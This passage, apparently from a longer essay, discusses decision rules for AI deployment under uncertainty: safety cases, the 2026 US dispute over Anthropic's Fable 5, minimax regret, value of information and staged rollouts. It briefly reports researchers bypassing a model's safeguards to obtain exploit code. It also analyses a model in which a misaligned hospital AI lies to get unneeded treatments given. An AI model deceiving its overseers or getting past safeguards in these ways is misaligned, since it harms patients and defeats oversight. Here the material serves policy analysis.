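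Suppose an official takes the full blame for a loss of 4 but gets credit for only a third of a gain of 6, which is 2. If p is the probability of the good outcome, deployment breaks even for the official when 2p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3, while for users it breaks even at p = 0.4. If p is 0.6, users can expect to gain 2 per period from deployment, but the official still has reason to refuse.

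A company that sells the capability may have the opposite bias, since it earns money from a release while some of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. This is a reason to be suspicious of either default when the person applying it has something at stake, but it does not show which default is right.

In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski argues that institutions that favor the status quo can prevent a society from learning whether innovations are any good. He discusses voting and two-party negotiation, where one side can often block change by withholding consent. A regulator who refuses an AI capability for lack of evidence about its effects on a population will have no more of that evidence next year, and can refuse again for the same reason. Manski weighs this lost learning against the possible benefits of deference, and looks for ways to learn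 within such institutions by varying what people receive and adjusting as results come in.

His argument partly supports Thierer's point about trial and error, but once everybody has a capability, nobody is left to compare them with. METR ran into this problem when programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Releasing everything at once can also leave it unknown whether the effect is good or bad, though it does reveal large, obvious harms.

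### The two defaults in practice

In 2026 the safety case was the most developed version of "hold back until there is proof of safety" in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, meant to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for use in a particular setting. The practice comes from other industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to write safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

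OpenAI has applied the idea to training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour.) OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release.

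These reviews rest on OpenAI's commitment, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For "Critical" capability, the framework also required safeguards during development. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI gave a model a Critical rating for the first time in September 2026. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release rather than cancelling it.

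This is milder than the strong precautionary principle, since "acceptably safe" and "sufficiently minimised" allow some risk. OpenAI also judges its own evidence. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight.

A safety case also argues only that the risk of certain harms is low enough, so whether a developer meets this burden of proof does not settle whether deployment does more good than harm. A companion app could pass the test and still leave its users slightly worse off on average. A system that finds software flaws could fail it even though keeping the system from defenders would do more damage than releasing it.

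In 2026's main dispute on this subject, the US government started from the opposite default. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

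A week later the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls to do so. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

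The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws and that perfect resistance to such bypasses is probably impossible at present. It also argued that recalling models over one narrow bypass would, as a general standard, essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers.

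The dispute was over what has to be proved. The Amazon report was enough to settle whether anyone could get around the safeguards, but judging the marginal effect requires knowing what Fable let people do that they could not already do. Anthropic later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. That is a strong reply to the evidence in the Amazon report, though it comes from the company that wanted to redeploy the product, and it doesn't show that nobody could have found a more dangerous bypass. The government had given no details of its concern in its letter.

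The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, though Mythos was still limited to selected organisations. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This extra precaution also blocked more harmless requests from legitimate users during ordinary programming.

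OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime that developers had not volunteered for. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion in August. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but both want Congress to set the procedure in law. The James Madison Institute objects to any vetting before release, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on speech.

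The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but was still keeping it secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Without a public standard, it is hard to say who now bears the burden of proof in the United States or what evidence would meet it.

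## The view that one should deploy to part of the population

Rules that put the burden of proof on one side usually approve or reject an innovation for everybody. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, argues that, where possible, it is better to decide how many people should get the innovation and how many should keep the status quo.

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) illustrates this with an imaginary disease called x-pox. Everyone in a community is about to catch it, and it kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. There is no time for a trial. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive.

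Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. If each treatment is equally likely to work, both policies save half the community on average, so expected value doesn't favour either. But splitting ensures that not everyone dies. The agency can hedge in this way, much as an investor divides savings between stocks and bonds, whereas a patient can't, since each gets only one treatment. The case for splitting is much stronger if the disease arrives in two waves. Half the people in the first wave die, but the agency learns which treatment works and can save everyone in the second.

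### Choosing the share

An even split suits x-pox because the two treatments are symmetrical. For other cases, Manski uses minimax regret, a rule Savage proposed in 1951. It picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same state of the world.

In the running example, suppose a share s of the population gets the capability. If full deployment is worth +6, deploying to everyone would have been best. Deploying to a share s yields only 6s, so the regret is 6(1 − s). If full deployment is worth −4, deploying to nobody would have been best, and the regret is 4s.

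| Share deployed | Regret if the effect is +6 | Regret if the effect is −4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Raising the share lowers the first regret and increases the second, so the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal. Setting 6(1 − s) = 4s gives s = 6/10, or 60%. In general, this share is the largest possible gain from deploying divided by the sum of that gain and the largest possible loss.

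Minimax regret changes less than maximin in response to doubts about the status quo. When the example allowed for things getting worse by 5 without the capability, maximin switched from deploying to nobody to deploying to everybody. The effect of deployment then ranged from −4 to +11, so minimax regret raised the share of the population given the capability from 60% to 11/15, or about 73%.

### Giving up some expected value

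Someone who trusts a definite probability has little reason to deploy to only part of the population. If effects are proportional to the number of users, deploying to 60% yields 60% of the expected value of full deployment. When the chance of the good outcome is 0.5, partial deployment has an expected value of +0.6, compared with +1 for full deployment. When the chance is 0.3, its expected value is −0.6, so deploying to nobody would be better. Partial deployment is worse than one of the two extremes at every probability except the break-even value of 0.4.

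Manski accepts this. A planner who maximises expected welfare may still prefer to deploy to part of the population if doubling a loss makes it more than twice as bad, as a cautious investor would, but otherwise treats everyone alike. Manski recommends minimax regret to planners who find no probability credible, because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every possible state. In the running example, the minimax-regret share has a maximum regret of 2.4. No other policy can guarantee less, because every share would have an expected regret of 2.4 if the chance of the good outcome were exactly 0.4.

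A decision-maker who can narrow the probability of success to a range can apply the same rule to expected values. If the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6, the expected value of full deployment is between −1 and +2, and the share of the population to deploy to is 2/3. Unlike the calculation from +6 and −4, this one uses what the decision-maker knows about the odds.

### Changing the share as evidence arrives

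Manski proposes adaptive diversification for decisions that come up repeatedly. The planner randomly selects a share of the population, observes the outcomes, uses them to narrow the range of possible effects, and recalculates the share for the next group.

His example is a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Without the programme, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. Nobody knows what the average would be with it, so it could be anything from 0 to 4. The best case is a gain of 1.3 grades and the worst a loss of 2.7, so the share of pupils to enrol is 1.3/4 = 32.5%. A year later, 90% of the first participants have completed their first grade, so their four-year average must be between 0.9 and 3.9.

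| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of the next group enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

For each group, the planner deploys the AI to the share of people that minimises that group's own largest possible regret. The planner learns from each deployment as a by-product, without asking one group to make a sacrifice for the next.

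Adaptive diversification differs from an ordinary trial mainly in scale. Manski notes that US trials for approval of a new drug typically give it to two or three thousand people, even when hundreds of thousands or millions might need it. Trials usually recruit volunteers, while adaptive diversification draws from everyone the policy would affect. Trials are also often too short to measure the outcome that matters. A heart drug trial may record cholesterol instead of heart attacks, whereas Manski's planner keeps measuring the outcome of interest and adjusts as results come in. At the end of a trial, the regulator approves the drug for everyone or for no one. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski 2007) applies adaptive diversification to drug licensing.

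Results may also differ when people are free to turn the innovation down. In the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment, 67% of the children in the programme later finished high school, against 49% of the others. Manski calculated that if parents could choose whether to enrol a child, the rate could, without further assumptions, be anything from 16% to 100%. At the bottom of that range, 16% of children would finish school either way and every other family would pick the wrong option. Most AI products are optional, so it makes sense to randomise who is offered one rather than who has to use it.

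However, learning alone does not justify a share as large as 60%. In a population of 10 million, giving a capability to 5% would provide half a million users to compare with everyone else. The other 5.5 million users would add little information, and they would be harmed too if the effect is bad. The reason to include them is to reduce the regret if the effect is good, which is 5.7 with a 5% share. A planner who worries more about causing harm than about withholding a benefit would choose the smaller share, but this means rejecting the equal weight that minimax regret gives to the two mistakes.

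### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Nobody objects when investors diversify, but Manski reports that his proposal to diversify how people are treated has been controversial. Two people with the same needs may get different treatment because of a random draw, which seems to violate the principle that equals should be treated equally.

He answers that the principle has two meanings. A random draw treats people equally beforehand, because everyone has the same chance, but it leaves them with different treatments afterwards. In x-pox, giving everyone the same treatment is equal in both senses. It also makes the outcomes equal, since either everybody lives or everybody dies. Some people may prefer that to choosing survivors by lottery.

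Democracies usually insist that similar people end up being treated the same. For example, people with the same income and deductions owe the same tax. But Manski points to many exceptions in the United States, including random tax audits, jury service, the green card lottery and the Vietnam draft. American states can also try out different laws, and medical ethics permits random assignment when nobody knows which treatment is better.

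These precedents only partly support his case. He concedes that governments did not introduce the lotteries to deal with uncertainty about policy. The draft and the green card lottery also distributed a burden or a benefit that could not go to everyone, whereas a company can often supply another copy of its software at little cost. Medical trials are a closer match, but patients consent to take part. A company that randomly offered a companion app to 60% of adults would have the consent of those who accepted it, but not of those it left out.

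Treating everyone alike can also be unfair. In the two datasets it examined, *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) found subgroups that responded very differently to the same treatment, so an all-or-nothing policy could leave some subgroups with much more regret than others. In the Kenyan experiment with an AI business assistant, giving it to everybody would have helped some owners and harmed others. A lottery would not remove that inequality for any one owner, but it would limit how many owners get the option that is worse for them.

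### Decisions that cannot be divided

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can choose which accounts get a feature, but it can't release a model's weights to only 60% of the world, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. Operating two systems side by side may also be expensive. If doing so cost 2 per period in the running example, the largest regret from a 60% share would rise to 4.4, and deploying to everyone would be better, with a largest regret of 4.

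When the choice has to be all or nothing, minimax regret favours deployment if the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows for a choice between two treatments. In the running example, the decision-maker deploys to everyone, and the largest regret is 4 instead of the 2.4 under partial deployment. Giving +6 and −4 a probability of one half each would lead to the same choice, so for indivisible decisions the rule is close to the fifty-fifty reasoning that people who reject arbitrary probabilities wanted to avoid.

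A decision-maker could instead toss a weighted coin that leads to full deployment 60% of the time and no deployment otherwise. The average regret is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 if the effect is good and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 if it is bad, the same as when deploying to 60% of the population. But the coin still results in deploying to everyone or no one, so there is no comparison group afterwards. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) distinguishes the two policies by squaring regret before averaging it, which gives large mistakes disproportionate weight. The worst-case average is then 5.76 for the 60% share and 14.4 for the coin.

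### Effects on people who do not use the capability

The formula assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. Manski's own counterexample is climate policy, where a government could set different emissions rules for different households, but everyone would live with the resulting climate. Many AI capabilities also have spillovers. For example, someone who never uses a companion app may see less of a friend who does.

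Spillovers can eliminate the benefit of hedging. Suppose the gain in the running example grows with the number of users, but the full loss of 4 occurs once a handful of criminals have the capability. If the effect is bad, deploying to 60% then has a regret of 4, the same as deploying to everyone. If the effect is good, it gives up part of the gain. The reasonable options are again deploying to everyone and deploying to nobody. This matters most for dual-use capabilities, since a random 60% of the population would include many criminals.

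### Where the range is drawn

If the possible loss in the running example were 40 instead of 4, the share would fall from 60% to 6/46, or 13%. The largest regret would then be 5.2, only slightly less than the 6 from not deploying at all. The share is the same whether the loss of 40 has an even chance or a one-in-a-million chance, as long as it is in the range. People who disagree about a capability can therefore agree to use minimax regret and still choose very different shares. A developer who expects an effect between −1 and +6 would deploy to 86% of the population, while a critic who expects one between −4 and +1 would deploy to 20%.

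Manski says that the list of possibilities is subjective but has to be credible. Small changes in what counts as credible can matter a lot. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) considers whether Colombia should raise the ability score that students need for a university subsidy. The data show the effect of the subsidy on students at the existing threshold, but the change would affect students above it, so one has to assume how quickly the effect can vary with the score.

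For the largest increase Qiu and Stoye consider, the best estimate is a net loss of about $6,400 per student affected. Under the strictest of three assumptions, the whole range for the effect is negative and the rule keeps the threshold unchanged. If the effect can vary twice as fast, the range runs from about −$14,500 to +$1,800, and the recommended share is 11%. If it can vary three times as fast, the share is 24%. Qiu and Stoye call their choice of the three values "admittedly ad hoc".

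The rule can become useless if there is no limit on how good outcomes can be. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) studies planners who judge treatments by a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median. Without that limit, their largest regret can be infinite whatever they do, and every policy then counts as optimal.

### More than one minimax-regret rule

Manski's formula gives a single share of the population when the range of possible effects is known exactly. In practice, the range is estimated from data with sampling error. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules then minimize maximum regret if the uncertainty that more data could not remove is large compared with the sampling error.

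Suppose a trial on volunteers measures a capability's effect with a standard error of 1, and the effect on the whole population could be up to 5 higher or lower. One minimax-regret rule applies Manski's formula almost exactly to the estimated range. The other uses a bell-curve formula that increases the share of the population given the capability more gradually.

| Trial result | Estimated range | Share under the first rule | Share under the second rule |
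|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 to +6 | 60% | 60% |
| +5 | 0 to +10 | 100% | 90% |
| +6 | +1 to +11 | 100% | 94% |

In the last row, the second rule withholds the capability from 6% of people even though the estimated range contains no harm. Any weighted average of the two rules is also a minimax-regret rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the first rule because it divides the population as seldom as possible, which is a consideration beyond maximum regret. They observe that someone who cares only about maximum regret should be indifferent between these rules, though the lack of a unique answer makes the method harder to explain to policymakers. Having several valid rules also gives a company or regulator some freedom to pick the one that suits it.

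When the trial is less precise, the minimax-regret rule may not give a partial share. Qiu and Stoye show that if the possible difference between volunteers and the population is no more than about 1.25 standard errors, the rule is to deploy to everyone after a positive result and to no one after a negative one. If that difference were 1 in the example above, a trial result of +0.1 would lead to full deployment, although the estimated range would run from −0.9 to +1.1. Manski's finding that the share is always fractional when the sign is unknown therefore depends on ignoring sampling error.

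### Limiting what an AI can influence

One can also limit how many decisions an AI system affects, rather than who gets it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a hospital that uses an AI to help decide whom to treat. The hospital doesn't know whether the AI is aligned (pursues the hospital's goals) or misaligned (tries to do harm). Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital controls which facts about patients the AI sees.

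Suppose the hospital knows that 30% of patients need treatment, but not which ones. It gives the AI a single fact that separates 10% of patients from the rest. An aligned AI can get those 10% treated if they all need it, for a gain of 0.1 per patient in the population. A misaligned AI can get them treated when none of them needs it, for a loss of 0.1. It can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which would be 45% of all patients, more than the known 30%. So the hospital can cap the damage even if it can't detect a lie.

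If the hospital reveals a fact that separates 30% of patients, the best and worst outcomes become +0.3 and −0.3. Manski's rule would assign 15% of patients to the AI, halfway between none and 30%. Fudenberg and Liang weight the best and worst outcomes, for instance by the probability that the AI is aligned. The hospital then assigns the full 30% to the AI if it thinks the AI is more likely than not to be aligned, and none if it thinks the AI is more likely to be misaligned. A compromise is best only at the break-even point, as with expected value in the running example.

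This changes when the hospital knows less. If 40% of patients need treatment and the AI sees a fact that separates them from the other 60%, a misaligned AI can claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment. This fits the total the hospital knows, but the hospital then treats 60% of patients, none of whom need it. The best outcome is +0.4 and the worst is −0.6. Keeping the separated group just under 20% of patients prevents this and limits the outcomes to about +0.2 and −0.2. Going beyond that adds 0.2 to the possible gain but 0.4 to the possible loss, so even a hospital that acts on expected value should stop at partial deployment if it puts the chance of misalignment between one-third and one-half.

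The model assumes that the AI is either fully aligned with the hospital or completely opposed to it, and that the hospital decides only once. It also assumes that the hospital has reliable figures for how many patients need treatment, which it uses to detect the larger lies. For a new capability with no such record, the hospital would have no comparable way to limit the AI's influence.

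## When it pays to find out before deciding

A hospital without such figures could collect them before letting the AI advise on any patient. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the hospital expects the figures to improve its decision. That expected improvement, before subtracting the cost of the research, is called the value of information.

In the running example, full deployment is equally likely to have an effect of +6 or −4 per period, so its expected value is +1. If the decision-maker could learn for certain which effect it has before deciding, they would deploy if it is +6 and hold back, getting 0, if it is −4. The expected value would then be 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, so the knowledge is worth up to 2 per period.

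The engineer Ronald Howard set out this kind of calculation in a 1966 article, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He called perfect information "clairvoyance" and pointed out that no real study can be worth more than it. In the example, a study that costs more than 2 per period is a waste of money, however good it is.

Real tests make mistakes. The table shows what a test is worth if it is equally reliable for good and bad effects.

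| Test is right | Chance of a good effect after a favourable result | Chance of a good effect after an unfavourable result | Expected value with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 100% | 0% | 3 | 2 |
| 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 1 | 0 |

The test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because no result would lead to a better decision. An unfavourable result lowers the chance of a good effect to 40%, which is the break-even point, so holding back is still no better than deploying.

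How much a quantity is worth studying depends on more than how uncertain it is. Howard's own example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible lowest bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the lowest bid was worth 27 times as much, because the company could then bid just below it and win the contract at the highest possible price.

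The calculation also helps people who can't settle on a single probability. If the chance of a good effect is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the best-estimate rule doesn't determine whether to deploy, but knowing the effect for certain is worth at least 1.6 per period at every probability in that range. People who disagree about whether to deploy could therefore agree to give up that much to find out. The value is highest, at 2.4, when the probability is 0.4, which makes the best estimate of the effect zero.

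### Waiting before an irreversible decision

Research takes time. Suppose the example lasts ten periods, the effect is equally likely to be good or bad, and research will reveal which at the end of the first period, whether or not anyone deploys. A company that waits gets 0 in the first period and an average of 3 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 27.

A company that deploys at once gets an average of 1 in the first period. If it can withdraw the capability after bad news, it also gets the 27, for a total of 28. If it can't, it gets an average of 1 in each of the ten periods, for a total of 10. So it should deploy at once if the decision is reversible and wait if it is not, even though the odds and the effects are the same in both cases.

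Two papers on the environment established this point. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered developing a natural area that nobody could later restore. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

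In the running example, such a planner would value deploying now at 10 and deploying one period later at 9, and so would deploy now. Waiting is worth 27, because the planner will learn in the meantime whether the effect is good or bad, so the planner has undervalued it by 18. Economists call this difference quasi-option value. It is a form of option value, the value of keeping open a choice that would otherwise be lost for good.

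Option value does not always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) warn in *Quasi-Option Value* against confusing option value with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. If the chance of a good effect is 95%, irreversible deployment is worth 55 over the ten periods and waiting is worth 51.3. Waiting has an option value of 1.8 but gives up an expected 5.5 in the first period. In this example, irreversibility raises the break-even probability from 40% to about 87%.

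There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries.

### When only use reveals the effect

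If the effect shows up only when people use the capability, nobody can learn about it by waiting. Suppose the chance of a good effect is 30%, so the best estimate of the effect is −1 per period, and one period of use will reveal whether it is good or bad. Someone who acts on that estimate alone never deploys, so they get 0 and never find out whether the effect is good.

A full deployment that the company can reverse loses an average of 1 in the first period. After that, the company continues only if the effect is good, so it gains an average of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 in each of the nine remaining periods. The total is −1 + 16.2 = 15.2. A trial on 10% of the population loses an average of only 0.1 in the first period, so if it is equally informative, the total is 16.1.

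The first users can expect to be worse off so that others can benefit later, which is not the case in Manski's adaptive diversification. There are therefore ethical as well as financial reasons for a small trial.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguished independent learning, which research can provide without development, from dependent learning, which requires some development. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental decisions. When learning depends on development, they added, the right policy depends on how much development it takes.

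### How fast to adopt a new technology

Economists have returned to this disagreement in work on AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

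In the numerical illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous in this way. If it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear. Each year without a disaster therefore slightly lowers the probability of danger, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. If disaster struck, half of the adopting sectors would be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage in a sector would be one to five times its output.

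In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption is slower for the better technology because the model assumes that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay does relatively little harm. But in sectors where the possible damage is small compared with output, adoption should be faster when the technology raises growth more.

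The delay depends on two assumptions. The first is that some sectors cannot switch back after adopting the technology. If they all could, then under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula it would be best to adopt the technology everywhere as soon as it was more productive than the old one. The second is that the disaster appears at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so society learns just as much by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this second assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they concede that early use might teach something.

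They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. Companies may even adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since AI disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. Separate taxes for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a regulator could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

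Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that the chance of noticing harm in the first of two periods equals the share of the population using the technology. The chance therefore rises from zero when no one uses it to certainty when everyone does. He compares this with learning in a laboratory, where the chance of discovering harm does not depend on use.

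The next table applies his model to the running example. It assumes that both periods count equally and that laboratory research will find any harm by the end of the first period. At a 38% chance of a good effect, the best estimate is −0.2.

| How people learn about harm | Can they withdraw the capability? | Best first-period share if the chance of a good effect is 50% | Best first-period share if the chance is 38% |
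|---|---|---|---|
| They don't learn in time | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 75% | 46% |
| From laboratory research | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory research | No | 0% | 0% |

When people learn from use and can withdraw the capability, even a mildly pessimistic decision-maker should deploy to everyone, because the knowledge is worth more than the expected loss. When they can't withdraw it, learning from use makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. The case for delay is strongest in the last row, where research would reveal the effect whether or not anyone used the capability, and early users would be stuck with any harm. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a similar situation.

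Gans thinks laboratory tests can identify only the direct effects of AI, not those that emerge as people adapt to it. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new ways to learn. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour more broadly once everyone uses it.

His model also makes small trials look much worse. In the ten-period example with a 30% chance of a good effect, deploying to 10% of people would reveal a bad effect only 10% of the time. If nobody noticed any harm, the chance of a good effect would rise from 30% to just 32%, which is too low to justify continuing. The trial would therefore be worth −0.1 instead of 16.1. It would be worth running only if the company deployed to at least 37% of the population.

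Much of the disagreement between fast and slow adoption therefore depends on what a small trial can reveal. A trial with a few hundred thousand users is easily large enough to measure whether a companion app makes its average user less lonely, but it may be too small to reveal a very rare harm, or one that appears only when most of a person's friends also use the app. The case for wide early use is strongest for this last kind of harm, but wide use also makes a capability hardest to withdraw.

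*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. A regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator does and may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. A company that scales up more slowly than the limit does so to keep its options open in case of bad news, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is good, because the guarantee covers uncertainty about the company but not about that probability.

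### Where learning first runs into trouble

Some research, like the invented survey of companion app users, would never show whether an effect is good or bad, no matter how long it ran. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can find out what is unknown. Research can also take too long to be worth waiting for. In the irreversible case with even odds, waiting is still better than deploying at once if the answer takes six of the ten periods, but not if it takes seven.

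Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the delayed benefit is a life-saving treatment, later knowledge can't help the patients who died in the meantime. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming that occurs during a delay may also be permanent. A fair calculation has to include the irreversible losses from both acting and waiting.

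If a rival is about to release a similar capability, holding back prevents less harm, because the rival's release could cause some of the same harm anyway. Every company can make this argument about the others, so it is also a reason for common rules. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. The 12-month limit reflects an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

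In Gan's main scenario, the company would need about 17 months of safety research, using all its computing power, to make its final model safe enough. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the company has at most 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the effect of a pause is uncertain in the same way as the effect of a release.

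Finally, a company may find it very hard to switch a capability off, even if it can in principle. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if the models turn out to harm learning. The programmers in METR's study did not want to work without AI again, and people attached to a companion app might suffer if it disappeared. Published model weights are an extreme case, since nobody can recall the copies.

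Even a small chance that the company cannot withdraw the capability can change the decision. At even odds of a good or bad effect, deploying at once was worth 28 when withdrawal was possible, and waiting was worth 27. Waiting is better if the chance that withdrawal is impossible is more than about 6%. A small trial is much less sensitive to this risk. With a 30% chance of a good effect, the fully informative 10% trial is still worth about 13.6 if none of its participants can ever stop using the capability, whereas the value of full deployment falls from 15.2 to −10.

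## What a staged rollout can reveal about the sign

The 10% trial in the last example was valuable because, by assumption, it revealed for certain whether the effect was good or bad. What a real trial reveals depends on its design and on what people measure.

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a capability in steps and uses the evidence from each step to decide on the next. A release can be gradual without using evidence this way. Software companies routinely give a new version to a small share of users first, which engineers call canary deployment. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) says the literature on this practice concerns releases judged on engagement or system metrics. Companies can use these metrics to check whether their servers can handle the load and whether people keep using the product. A companion app that made people lonelier could do well on both, since lonelier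 people might talk to it more.

### Designing a rollout to learn

A company that wants to know whether its companion app relieves loneliness should start with a pool of people drawn from everyone a full release would reach. It gives the app to a randomly chosen part of this pool and withholds it from the rest, who serve as the comparison group. Without this group, the company couldn't tell whether a change in loneliness came from the app or from something else, such as a hard winter.

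Before the rollout starts, the company writes down which outcomes it will measure, when, and how it will calculate the effect. If it chose afterwards from twenty measures of wellbeing, it could expect one to show a "significant" effect by chance, even if the app did nothing. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends registering such plans publicly and notes that machine learning conferences do not require it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials because the field still lacks common standards.

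The company also needs a rule for stopping, such as withdrawing the app if users become clearly lonelier than the comparison group. The rule has to allow for how often the company looks at the data. With the usual threshold, checking once gives a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there, and checking five times as the data come in raises that chance to about 14%.

Finally, a rule for expanding sets the evidence required for the next stage. Manski's adaptive diversification uses the minimax-regret formula for this. If effects build up slowly, some of the comparison group has to stay without the app during later stages.

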